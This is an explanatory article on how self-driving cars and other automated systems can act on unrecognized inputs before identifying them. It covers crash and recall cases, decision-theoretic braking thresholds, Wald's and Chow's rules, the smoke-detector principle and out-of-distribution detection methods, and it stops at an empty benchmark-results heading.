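# Acting safely on unrecognized inputs before identifying them

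## Whether to identify an input before responding to it

Self-driving cars and many other automated systems sort what they sense into categories, such as pedestrian, bicycle or truck, and choose their actions partly by category. Sooner or later, such a system meets an unrecognized input, one that it cannot confidently place in any category it knows. Its designers have to decide in advance whether the system should wait until it has identified the input or respond at once to signs of danger that do not depend on what the input is.

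A car is travelling on a wet road at dusk when something pale and indistinct appears in its lane, and its software cannot tell whether it is a plastic bag or a child. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres every second, so taking a second to identify the object leaves 14 metres less in which to stop. Braking hard for a bag is also risky, because the driver behind may not stop in time. IT-Online, in a news report on research at the Belgian university KU Leuven, describes almost the same scene and adds that human drivers may not be sure what the blurred shape is, but they know that it looks more like a person than like a paper bag. Identification therefore comes in degrees, and the practical question is how much of it a system should wait for before responding.

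### How a category enters the decision

Driving software has traditionally worked as a chain of five steps: detect, classify, predict, plan and act. The names vary between sources. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control, with classification inside perception. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a shorter list for autonomous systems in general: sense, understand, decide and act. On the wet road, a camera, a radar or a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) first detects something at a certain spot. The software then labels it, predicts where it will be over the next few seconds, and plans a path and a speed that keep clear of it. The brakes and steering carry out the plan.

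A label can do harm at two points in this chain. One is the step from classification to prediction, where a wrong or missing label misdirects everything after it. Kapse notes that a detector typically passes on only a box around the object and a class label, without the surrounding context. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) note in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* that classifiers often compute a probability for every class, but the prediction step usually receives only the most likely class. A shape scored as 51% bag and 49% child would then be passed on as a bag.

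Ivanovic and colleagues also counted how often labels change. In Lyft's public dataset of 1,118 hours of driving data from Palo Alto, California, 2.1% of the tracked road users switched class during observation, most often between "unknown" and a known class. About 72% of the tracked objects were labeled "unknown". Waiting briefly did not help much, because a majority vote over half a second of labels corrected only 1–3% of the switches.

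In March 2018, a car driven by a developmental Uber system struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The system's predictions of how an object would move depended on how it labelled the object, according to the *Vehicle Automation Report* by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash. The system labelled each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and then usually assigned it a goal. For instance, a vehicle in a travel lane got the goal of moving with the traffic in that lane. The system generated possible paths from the goal and the object's tracking history, meaning its stored past positions. An object labelled "other" got no goal. The system treated it as stationary and did not consider it a possible obstacle unless it was directly on the car's path. When a label changed, the system stopped using the object's tracking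 history for new predictions.

The other weak point is between planning and acting, where doubt about the hazard can delay a response that is ready. When Uber's software detected an emergency, it suppressed planned braking for one second while it verified the nature of the hazard and calculated another path, or while the human operator took control. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. At 45 mph, the top speed for the Tempe tests, a car travels about 20 metres in one second.

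Current systems follow the chain less strictly. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo describes a move from specialized modules, such as one for pedestrians and another for cars, to fewer, larger models. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, semantic attributes and learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers that can carry information that has no label. Another component turns these into predictions and candidate paths, so the system need not reduce a strange object to a single label before planning around it. A separate validation layer then checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws. Waymo says its explicit objects and attributes make this kind of check possible, so an error in them could presumably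 still matter.

### Risk cues and unfamiliarity scores

A classification-gated response is a safety response that the system chooses or withholds based on how it has categorized the input. Uber's handling of "other" objects is an example. The alternative is to respond to a risk cue, a sign of possible harm that the system can detect without identifying the input. The clearest example is something in the road ahead.

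Aurora (2021), a developer of self-driving trucks, describes a design of this type. Its software classifies the measurements it can, including those from exhaust clouds and sensor artefacts, and tags the rest as generic objects. It tracks any of these objects that move and predicts their paths. In the company's demonstration, a box falls off a pickup truck and the vehicle stops even though the software can't categorize the box. This is a single clip chosen by the company, so it shows that the design can work but not how often it does.

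Aurora's design still uses classification. A cloud of exhaust can fill a lane just as a box can, and the label "exhaust" prevents a needless stop. The main difference from Uber's 2018 system is that Aurora's software takes an object into account even without a label, whereas Uber's ignored an unlabeled object unless it was already in the vehicle's path.

Categories can also reveal dangers that occupancy would not. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire on the road ahead. The lanes are clear, but a vision-language model, which has learned from both images and text, can recognize the scene and prompt the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control, so it runs them alongside faster processing of the sensor data.

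An unfamiliarity score measures how unlike the training data an input is. Researchers use such scores for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, defines this as detecting test samples that come from a different distribution than the training data, and the definition does not include harm. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, put the idea in a formula: an input *x* with label *y* is a "corner case" when *P*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0 under the distribution of the training data. Adding similar data to the training set does not change the hazard on the road, but they point out that the input then stops being a corner case.

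How unfamiliar a situation is does not determine how dangerous it is. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) contrasts two situations that are missing from the training data. Entering a freeway for the first time does not increase the potential for a collision, but a person suddenly walking in front of the car increases it greatly. Schmidt and colleagues add that a familiar situation can remain risky, such as a row of parked cars from which a child might appear. A good unfamiliarity score would be high for the freeway entrance and low for the parked cars, even though the car has more reason to brake near the parked cars. A high score can still justify some caution, because it indicates that the system's labels and predictions are less trustworthy than usual.

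### Four kinds of unrecognized input

The simplest kind of unrecognized input belongs to a new category. In an example from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), a system trained on data without bicycles needs some way to flag a bicycle as an unknown concept. Researchers call this semantic shift. Open-set recognition addresses it by classifying inputs from known categories and rejecting those that belong to none of them. The 2021 survey reports that most work on OOD detection also concentrates on semantic shift.

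An object from a known category can also appear in an unusual form. Aurora mentions trailers pulling stacks of antique living room furniture. Another example is a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, as in Tempe, which may be hard to identify because several known labels partly fit. Schmidt and colleagues group unknown variants of known categories with wholly new objects, which makes sense for a novelty detector. But a driving system can fail differently on the two, since it can keep switching labels for an object that partly fits several categories.

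An ordinary object may go unrecognized because the sensor data is poor. Fog, overexposure and a blurred camera can all cause this, as can driving at night with a model trained on daytime images. Hodge and colleagues describe this as covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes but the right label for a given input, *p*(*y*|*x*), does not. Risk cues offer less protection in these conditions than against a new object in clear air, because fog thick enough to hide what something is may also hide that it is there. Waymo uses radar partly because it works through heavy rain, fog and dust.

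Finally, there may be no single object to name. A closed freeway lane consists of cones, signs and empty asphalt, all of them familiar. In a July 2026 filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. On one day in May, seven of them had driven between cones into closed lanes. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, counts at least eight similar incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more after a software update. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reports that Waymo paired the resulting recall with another over manual traffic control, which also has to be understood from the whole scene. A car can't tell that a lane is closed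 by checking for obstacles, because the lane may be empty precisely because it is closed. It has to respond to something like the line of cones. The software remedy that Waymo rolled out in June partly did this by making cars slow down when they detected that they *might* be in a construction zone.

These kinds mix freely in practice. The shape on the wet road could be a child in a strange costume, behind a rain-spattered lens.

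### Counting false alarms and misses

A false alarm is a safety response when there was no danger, such as an emergency stop for a plastic bag. A miss is the absence of a response, or a late one, when there was danger. With a given detector, a lower threshold for acting generally means fewer misses and more false alarms. *Driving Through Ghosts*, a paper from the Toyota Research Institute, notes that safe systems typically accept *Driving Through Ghosts*-style errors, 

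that is, avoiding obstacles that are not there, in exchange for fewer missed detections, and that this caution can itself be dangerous. Where to set the threshold depends on what each error costs, which is a matter for decision theory.

Researchers who test unfamiliarity scores mostly report two numbers. One is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores above a random familiar one. Suppose three unfamiliar inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four familiar ones score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The input at 0.9 scores above all four familiar ones, and those at 0.7 and 0.4 score above three each, so the unfamiliar input scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs and the AUROC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *OpenOOD* (2022) describes the curve as relating the share of targets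 caught to the share of false alarms.

The other number is the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs, which papers often write as FPR@95. Suppose a test contains 100 unfamiliar inputs and 1,000 familiar ones. The tester lowers the threshold until 95 of the unfamiliar inputs score above it, and finds that 200 of the familiar ones do too, so the false-alarm rate is 20%. On a road where a car passes 1,000 familiar objects for every unfamiliar one, a detector with that rate would raise about 200 false alarms for each unfamiliar object.

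*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) notes that AUROC summarizes all thresholds, while FPR@95 describes only one. The two can disagree badly. For example, a detector that scores 90% of unfamiliar inputs above every familiar input and the other 10% below every familiar input has a respectable AUROC of 0.90. But to catch 95% of the unfamiliar inputs, it must also flag every familiar one, a false-alarm rate of 100%. Hodge and colleagues advise developers to write their requirements as a false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate, rather than asking for "a robust OOD detector".

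*OpenOOD* treats familiar inputs as the positives, so its FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Treating unfamiliar inputs as the positives instead leaves AUROC unchanged but can change FPR@95 considerably.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show which policy follows from the probability and severity of each outcome, but it can't supply those figures. Experiments can compare designs on the same inputs and measure how often each one fails, though only on the strange inputs that the researchers thought to include. Crash investigations give the most detail about a single event. For NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report on the Tempe crash, investigators had moment-by-moment records of how the software had classified the pedestrian.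 Such records can show that a mechanism operated once, but not how often it operated without harm. Recall filings cover whole fleets and give dates and counts, but manufacturers write them and can be brief about causes. In its July 2026 filing, Waymo left the entry for the cause blank and attributed the defect to the wrong priority among hazards "and/or" a failure to recognize the construction zone, so the filing doesn't show how many of the cars had failed to identify the closure. Service records, such as complaints and logs of needless stops, are the best source on false alarms in ordinary use, although they may not distinguish a needless stop from one that prevented an injury.

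## What decision theory says about acting before identification

A car that meets a pale shape in its lane can brake or carry on. Let *p* be the probability that carrying on leads to harm. Let *H* be the harm that braking would avert if the danger is real, less whatever the braking itself costs, and let *C* be the cost of braking for nothing. Braking gains *H* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. On average it pays when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

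*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

The right-hand side is the intervention threshold. It is 10% if *H* is nine times *C*, and about 0.1% if *H* is 1,000 times *C*.

To find *p*, the system multiplies its belief in each category by the chance that an object of that category would come into conflict with the car, and adds up the products. Suppose it holds these beliefs about an object at the roadside:

| Category | Belief | Chance of conflict | Contribution to *p* |
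|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Bicycle | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Unknown | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.35 |

No label has a probability above 0.5, so a system that required a majority would still be waiting. But if *H* is 1,000 times *C*, then *p* is about 350 times the threshold. Even if the object were certainly a vehicle, the least risky of the three, the chance of conflict would be 200 times the threshold. Identifying an object helps a decision only if it could change the best action. Here the car should brake whatever the object is, so identifying it has no value for this decision.

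If a collision would be worse for some categories than for others, each category needs its own *H* in the sum. For the shape scored as 51% bag and 49% child, nearly all the expected harm comes from the possibility that it is a child, even though "bag" is the more likely label.

### The value of waiting

Identification starts to matter when *H* is smaller. If *H* is only twice *C*, the threshold is one third, and 0.35 is barely above it. Braking at once then gains 0.35 × 2*C* − 0.65*C*, or 0.05*C* on average. A car that could learn the category first would carry on for a vehicle and brake for a bicycle or an object of no known category. Braking would gain 0.5*C* for the bicycle and 0.2*C* for the unknown object, so the average gain over all three possibilities would be 0.21*C*. Identifying the object first would therefore add 0.16*C* if it took no time.

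In practice, identification takes time, and some of the harm may become unavoidable in the meantime. In this example, waiting is still better as long as more than two thirds of *H* can still be avoided after the delay. When *H* is 1,000 times *C*, waiting is better only if a far smaller share of *H* becomes unavoidable. A system that would otherwise brake can gain at most (1 − *p*)*C* by waiting, however much it learns, because waiting can only prevent needless stops. Here that maximum is 0.65*C*, while losing the chance to avoid just 1% of *H* adds 3.5*C* to the expected loss.

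However, the harm that braking can avert starts to shrink only when the car no longer has room to stop. Suppose the car is doing 50 km/h on wet asphalt, its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, and the object is 30 metres ahead. The car needs about 19 metres to stop, so it can wait roughly three quarters of a second before braking. If it waited one second, it would hit the object at about 20 km/h, and if it waited a second and a half, at about 36 km/h. If the object were 100 metres away, the car would have more than five seconds to look before it had to brake. Waiting can therefore be better even when *H* is enormous, so long as the car keeps enough room to stop and some margin for errors in its distance estimate.

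### Wald's sequential test

Every new camera frame adds some evidence, and the system needs a rule for when it has enough. Abraham Wald gave the classic rule in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). It compares two hypotheses, say "hazard" and "no hazard", using a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under the first than under the second. The test multiplies the ratios for successive observations. It stops and accepts "hazard" if the product rises to an upper limit, or "no hazard" if it falls to a lower one. Otherwise, it takes another observation.

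*Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) leaves the investigator to choose how often to tolerate each kind of error, and these rates set the limits. If α is the accepted rate of false alarms and β the accepted rate of misses, the upper limit is approximately (1 − β)/α and the lower one β/(1 − α). With 1% false alarms and 0.1% misses, the limits are about 100 and 0.001. Suppose a hazard-like frame triples the ratio and any other frame divides it by three. The test then declares a hazard once hazard-like frames outnumber the others by five, and dismisses it once the others outnumber them by seven. At ten frames a second, declaring a hazard takes at least half a second, or about 7 metres of travel at 50 km/h.

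Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential test, whichever hypothesis is true. This result counts every observation equally, but for a car approaching an obstacle, waiting for another frame is much more dangerous late in the approach than early. A rule suited to braking would require less evidence as the distance shrank. At the last moment when braking could still help, further evidence would come too late, so the car should apply the intervention threshold.

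The proof also assumes that each of the two hypotheses specifies exactly how the observations are distributed. An unrecognized input may fit neither, and if its frames keep alternating between hazard-like and harmless, the ratio can stay between the limits for a long time. The formula in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* is for independent observations, but ten consecutive frames through the same smeared lens may provide little more evidence than one.

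The likelihood ratio also doesn't account for how often hazards occur. If one object in 10,000 is a hazard, a ratio of 100 raises the probability of a hazard to only about 1%. That justifies braking if *H* is 1,000 times *C*, but not if *H* is 50 times *C*.

### Chow's reject option

Another classic rule lets a classifier decline to name an input. C. K. Chow developed it for machines that read printed characters, such as the magnetic-ink numerals on checks. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints his 1957 and 1970 papers on the rule.

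In the 1957 paper, the designer assigns a loss to every combination of true character and decision, including the decision to reject. Chow points out that reading a four as an asterisk may do less damage than reading it as a nine. For each decision, the machine multiplies the loss for each character by that character's probability and adds up the results, then chooses the decision with the smallest total. The braking rule uses the same calculation, with "brake" and "carry on" as the decisions instead of character names.

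The 1970 paper treats all errors as equally costly, which gives a simpler rule. The machine rejects an input when the most probable class has a probability below 1 − *t*. If correct readings cost nothing, *t* is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. If handing a check to a clerk costs a tenth as much as misreading it, the machine rejects any character whose most probable class has a probability below 90%. Chow also showed that *t* is the marginal rate at which errors fall as rejections rise. At *t* = 0.1, ten more rejections prevent about one more error, and the machine would have read the other nine characters correctly.

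The roadside object in the table has a top probability of 0.4, so Chow's rule would reject it for any *t* below 0.6. That is reasonable if the task is to name the object. But the rule assigns a fixed loss to rejection. This suits a check, which can wait for the "rescan or manual inspection" Chow describes, but not a car that keeps getting closer to the object.

A system's confidence about what an object is is also a poor guide to how dangerous the object is. A shape that is equally likely to be a paper bag or a plastic bag fails the 90% test, even though both are harmless. The car may still have to brake for a cyclist whom the system recognizes with 99% confidence.

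Chow's reject rule assumes that the designer knows every class and how noise distorts it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. An object from a new category is an extreme case, because a classifier that must divide all the probability among known classes might give one of them 95% and accept the object. Later researchers added a "distance reject" for inputs far from every known class, which works much like an unfamiliarity score.

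### Slowing down while looking

Besides carrying on or braking hard, a car can slow down gently. Suppose *H* is 1,000 times *C*, and gentle slowing averts half of *H* but causes a loss of 0.05*C* when it proves needless. If *p* is 0.1%, the expected loss is about 1*C* for either carrying on or braking hard, and about 0.55*C* for slowing. Slowing is the best of the three for any *p* between about 0.01% and 0.19%. Below that range the car should carry on, and above it, as with the 35% in the table, it should brake hard.

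These figures leave out the main advantage of slowing, the option to stop later. The car that was 30 metres from an object at 50 km/h could not wait a full second at that speed and still stop in time. If it brakes gently during that second, slowing by 2 metres per second (about 7 km/h), it can still stop about 3 metres short of the object. If the object turns out to be a bag, the car has lost very little time and can speed up again.

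A gentle response is often worthwhile because the first bit of protection tends to help the most. Randolph Nesse illustrates this with coughing in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*. Coughing twice an hour may do a lot against a bronchial infection, but coughing four times an hour takes twice the energy and is unlikely to help twice as much. The best level of defence is the point beyond which the burden of a little more would outweigh its benefit. Since the body cannot hit that level exactly, it should err on whichever side does less harm. That is often slightly too much defence, but not where the harm rises suddenly, as it does when a fever gets high enough to cause seizures. The harm from braking harder also rises suddenly at the point where the driver behind can no longer stop in time.

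A partial response is not always a safe compromise. A car already crossing an intersection may be safer clearing it than slowing down in the path of cross traffic. Designers therefore have to match the response to the situation, whether they set it by hand or train a policy to choose it.

### Rare hazards and frequent alarms

The examples so far took *p* as given, but on a real road it depends heavily on how rare hazards are. Suppose a car meets one hazard per 100,000 km, and its software watches for a risk cue that catches 99% of hazards and raises one false alarm per 1,000 km. Over 100,000 km, the car gets on average 0.99 true alarms and 100 false ones, so the probability of harm given an alarm is only about 1%. Acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if *H*/*C* exceeds 100/0.99, or about 101.

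Even if the system caught every hazard, the ratio would still have to exceed 100. Reducing false alarms to one per 10,000 km would lower the threshold to about 10. When hazards are this rare, designers can lower this threshold much more by removing false alarms than by eliminating the last 1% of misses.

Whether *H*/*C* exceeds 101 depends on what a needless stop does. If it only annoys the passengers, the ratio could easily be in the thousands. But if one needless stop in 100 caused a crash as bad as the one the stop was meant to prevent, the ratio would be at most 100, and the car would do better to ignore the cue.

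Taking a second look can be better than acting at once. Suppose it rules out 90% of the false alarms but also dismisses 5% of the real hazards that the cue caught. Over 100,000 km it prevents 90 needless stops and misses about 0.05 more hazards, so it is better than acting at once as long as *H* is below about 1,800 times *C*. If the delay also loses a tenth of the harm reduction that braking could achieve, the break-even point falls to about 630 times *C*. When *H* is 1,000 times *C*, the second look is therefore worth taking only if it is quick. Uber's one-second suppression of braking in 2018 was a trade-off of this kind, and whether it was worthwhile depended on how much stopping distance was lost during the delay.

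### The smoke-detector principle

Animals face the same problem. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains why natural selection would favour defences that often go off when there is no danger. The principle applies when responding does little harm, failing to respond does great harm, and the danger is uncertain. If fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, an animal should flee from any noise with more than a 1% chance of being a lion. Nesse divides the calories used in fleeing by the full harm of the attack, because the animal uses those calories whether or not there is a lion. This gives the same threshold as *C*/(*C* + *H*), where *H* is the harm of the attack minus *C*.

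In another of Nesse's examples, an impala hears a noise that is too loud for a mouse but not loud enough to definitely be a lion. *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* says that investigating the noise before deciding what to do would be slow and risky. Panic lets the impala start reacting before it understands the situation.

In the lion example, 99% of responses to noises right at the threshold are false alarms. Nesse applies that figure to all responses, but louder noises are more likely to be lions, so the overall share of false alarms is lower. Nesse's earlier paper gives figures for a case in which the harm is 1,000 times as bad as responding. If danger and harmless causes produce equal numbers of cues, and the average strengths of the two kinds of cue are two standard deviations apart, about half of all responses are false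 alarms. If only 10% of the cues come from danger, the share rises to 89%. Doubling the separation with the same 10%, which is equivalent to giving the animal better senses, lowers the share to 65%. A high rate of false alarms can therefore occur with a well-set threshold, but it can also be a sign of poor sensing.

There is little evidence that real defences follow the principle. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* cites findings that people who are not very prone to anxiety have lower survival than those in the middle of the range, partly because more of them die in accidents as young adults. This fits the idea that too few alarms are dangerous, but it does not show where the threshold should be. Nesse looked for measured distributions of signals and noise in biological defences and found none.

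Alarms also change the systems that produce them. Animals learn to ignore a cue that repeatedly turns out to be harmless, and drivers may do the same with a warning light. Nesse describes the opposite effect in panic, where an attack without any danger can lower the threshold for the next one. A threshold can also become unsuitable when the surroundings change. *Evolutionary psychiatry* attributes much needless suffering to thresholds that suited more dangerous ancestral environments. Similarly, a braking threshold set for crowded streets could be wrong for an open freeway.

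Responding to a cue without knowing its cause can also produce the wrong response. Nesse notes that when a failing heart pumps too little blood, the kidneys retain fluid as if the body were dehydrated, which worsens the heart failure. In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle, stopping in the lane behind it would be a poor substitute for turning around. A response that takes little effort is safe to trigger early only if it is at least tolerable for most of the things that could have triggered it.

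There is also a moral difference between animals and cars. An impala that flees unnecessarily uses its own energy, but a car that brakes unnecessarily may injure the people behind it, who did not choose the threshold. *C* has to include harm to them.

### Two objections to the rule

A system that adds up risks over categories is still classifying, but it can act without settling on one label, even when several remain plausible. The total is the probability of a conflict given the sensor data, and the system could estimate it directly from an object's position and closing speed. Labels can still improve the estimate, as they do when Aurora's software recognizes a cloud of exhaust.

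The "unknown" row is a more serious difficulty, because nobody can have good data on how often objects of unknown kinds cause conflicts, so the 0.4 in the table is a guess. As the true figure varies from 0 to 1, *p* varies from 0.23 to 0.53. The car should brake across that whole range if *H* is 1,000 times *C*. If *H* is only twice *C*, the car should brake only when the true figure is above about 0.34, so the decision depends on the guess.

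The other objection is that designers rarely know *H* and *C*, but they need only the ratio, and often only a rough idea of it. When *p* is 0.35, braking is right whenever *H* is more than about 1.9 times *C*, so an estimated ratio of 1,000 could be too high by a factor of 500 without changing the decision. The objection is stronger for rare hazards, where the break-even ratio was 101 and reasonable people could disagree about whether the true ratio is higher or lower. Service records of the effects of needless stops can narrow down *C*, but the value of an injury avoided is partly an ethical judgement.

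Designers can set a limit on errors instead of stating a ratio. Wald's test works this way, and Chow's 1957 paper offers a version that minimizes errors for a fixed rate of rejection. The limit still implies a ratio. In the rare-hazard example, a company whose cars stop at every alarm accepts about 101 needless stops to catch one real hazard, so it is treating a missed hazard as at least 101 times as bad as a needless stop.

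## Experiments on recognizing that an input is unfamiliar

In the roadside example, the system held a belief of 0.3 that the object belonged to no known category. An ordinary classifier has nowhere to put such a belief. Its last layer computes one number, the logit, for each category in its training data. The softmax function then turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

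A classifier's probabilities always add up to 100%. If its only categories are pedestrian, bicycle and vehicle, it divides the 100% among those three even when the input is a sofa.

A classifier often favours one category even when the input belongs to none of them. Training teaches it where the boundaries between categories lie, and its confidence grows with distance from a boundary. For example, a classifier might separate trucks from cars by height alone, with the truck logit exceeding the car logit by 4 for every metre above 2 metres. It would give a 2.5-metre truck an 88% probability of being a truck, but an 8-metre house more than 99.99999999%, because the house is further from the boundary. Real networks use many more features but have the same problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a classifier trained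 on cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an airplane that has features separating the two.

### Open-set recognition

Open-set recognition was an early attempt to let classifiers reject such inputs. Scheirer and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, used the term "open space" for the region far from any training example. They defined open space risk as the share of a classifier's accepted region that lies in open space:

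*R*(*f*) = ∫_O *f*(*x*) d*x* / ∫_S *f*(*x*) d*x*.

Here *f*(*x*) is 1 where the classifier accepts *x* as a known category and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space, and S is a region large enough to hold both O and the training examples. If the trucks in the training data were 2 to 4 metres tall and S runs up to 20 metres, the height classifier accepts an 18-metre range, of which 16 metres are open space, so its open space risk is 16/18, or about 0.89. Adding an upper limit of 4.5 metres would reduce the risk to 0.2. Scheirer and colleagues similarly added a second boundary parallel to the first. They minimized open space risk together with errors on the training data, because a classifier could avoid open space risk entirely by rejecting everything.

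*OpenOOD v1.5* adapts the definition to weight the accepted region by how often inputs fall there. Under this version, a detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 20% of unfamiliar ones has a risk of 0.20/(0.20 + 0.95), or about 0.17.

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2016) applied the idea to deep networks with a method called OpenMax. For each category, OpenMax averages the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances between those images' logits and their average. For a new image, OpenMax measures the distance from the average of each of the highest-scoring categories and reduces that category's logit according to how extreme the distance is. The total amount removed becomes the logit of a new "unknown" category, and OpenMax applies softmax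 to all the logits, including the new one.

For example, a network with two categories might produce logits of 6 and 2, which softmax turns into a 98% probability for the first category. If the image is so far from that category's average that OpenMax moves 90% of the 6 to "unknown", the logits become 0.6, 2 and 5.4, and softmax gives "unknown" a probability of 96%.

Vaze and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that the more accurately a classifier sorted known categories, the better it rejected unknown ones. They trained ordinary classifiers more carefully and used the highest logit to score how familiar an input was, which matched or beat many purpose-built methods.

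Later results support this only for simple scores. *OpenOOD v1.5* trained classifiers on 200 categories using seven recipes, with accuracies from 83.4% to 87.3%. When the top softmax probability was used to detect unfamiliar images that resemble the known categories, the recipes ranked in the same order as they did by accuracy, except that two neighbouring recipes swapped places. With ASH, a method that first deletes most of the weaker activations in a late layer, the most accurate classifier was the worst of the seven at detecting these images.

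Open-set recognition has since largely merged with OOD detection. The two fields once differed mainly in their tests. Open-set researchers split one dataset into known and unknown categories, while OOD researchers kept the training set whole and took unfamiliar images from elsewhere. *OpenOOD* reported in 2022 that this difference was shrinking as OOD researchers began testing on categories that were harder to tell apart from the training categories.

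### Scores from an ordinary classifier

The simplest unfamiliarity score uses the largest softmax probability, max *p*ₖ, and treats a low value as a sign of unfamiliarity. The energy score uses the logits before softmax:

*E*(*x*) = −log Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ).

A higher energy means a less familiar input. The two scores can disagree, as in these invented examples:

| Input | Logits: pedestrian, bicycle, vehicle | Largest probability | Energy |
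|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in clear view | 9, 5, 4 | 0.976 | −9.02 |
| Unfamiliar object | 3, −1, −2 | 0.976 | −3.02 |
| Pedestrian pushing a bicycle | 8, 8, 1 | 0.500 | −8.69 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it gives the clear pedestrian and the unfamiliar object the same confidence. Energy also reflects how large the logits are, so it distinguishes the two. The pedestrian with a bicycle has a low largest probability because two labels fit, but its energy is close to the clear pedestrian's. But energy would fail on the 8-metre house if the house's truck logit were as extreme as its height.

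Other methods use the network's features, the list of numbers that it computes just before the logits. Mahalanobis scoring starts by averaging the features of each category's training images to get a centre *μ*. It also computes a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together. For a new input with features *φ*, it computes the squared distance to every centre and keeps the smallest:

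*d* = min over categories *c* of (*φ* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*φ* − *μ*_c).

This measure differs from an ordinary distance because it divides by the normal variation. If two independent features have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, an input 3 units from the centre along the first has a squared distance of 1, and an input 3 units from the centre along the second has a squared distance of 36.

Mahalanobis scoring treats each category as a single oval cloud, but a category such as "vehicle" might form several clusters. Nearest-neighbour scoring avoids that assumption. It stores the features of the training images, scaled to the same length, and scores a new input by its distance to the *k*-th nearest. With *k* = 1, one odd training image can make an unfamiliar input look familiar. If the three nearest stored images are at distances of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.65, the score is 0.05 with *k* = 1 but 0.65 with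 *k* = 3.

Developers typically set the threshold for any of these scores so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. They don't need unfamiliar examples to do this, but they also don't learn how many unfamiliar inputs will pass.

### Scores that use words

Vision-language models can compare an image with words for things that the classifier was never meant to recognize. Most methods of this kind use CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions to give an image and its matching text similar embeddings. An early method, MCM, compares an image only with the names of the known categories and takes the largest softmax probability. NegLabel adds thousands of "negative" words from the WordNet dictionary that are far in meaning from the known categories. Its score is the share of the softmax total that goes to known names:

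*S* = Σ_known exp(*s*/*τ*) / Σ_known and negative exp(*s*/*τ*),

where *s* is the similarity between the image and a word, and *τ* is a scaling constant, often 0.01.

If the known categories are cat and dog, a photograph of a teapot might have a similarity of 0.20 to "cat", 0.24 to "dog" and 0.27 to the negative word "teapot". MCM gives "dog" 98%. NegLabel assigns most of the total to "teapot", leaving only 5% for the two known categories combined.

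Two methods from 2026 refine the negative words. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* that CLIP learned to compare images with text, whereas NegLabel selects its words by comparing text with text. Their method, InterNeg, instead compares candidate words with 16 sample images from each known category. During use, it also turns images it confidently rejects into new negative entries.

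In *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) prove that a word's embedding is generally not the best stand-in for a category of images. Their method therefore starts with word embeddings and moves them towards the images it receives. It uses images with a NegLabel score of at least 0.95 to adjust the stand-ins for known categories, and images with a score of at most 0.05 to adjust those for negative categories. It makes no adjustment for images with scores in between.

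A language model can also suggest the alternatives. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses GPT-4 to generate labels and CLIP to compare images with them.

### Benchmark results

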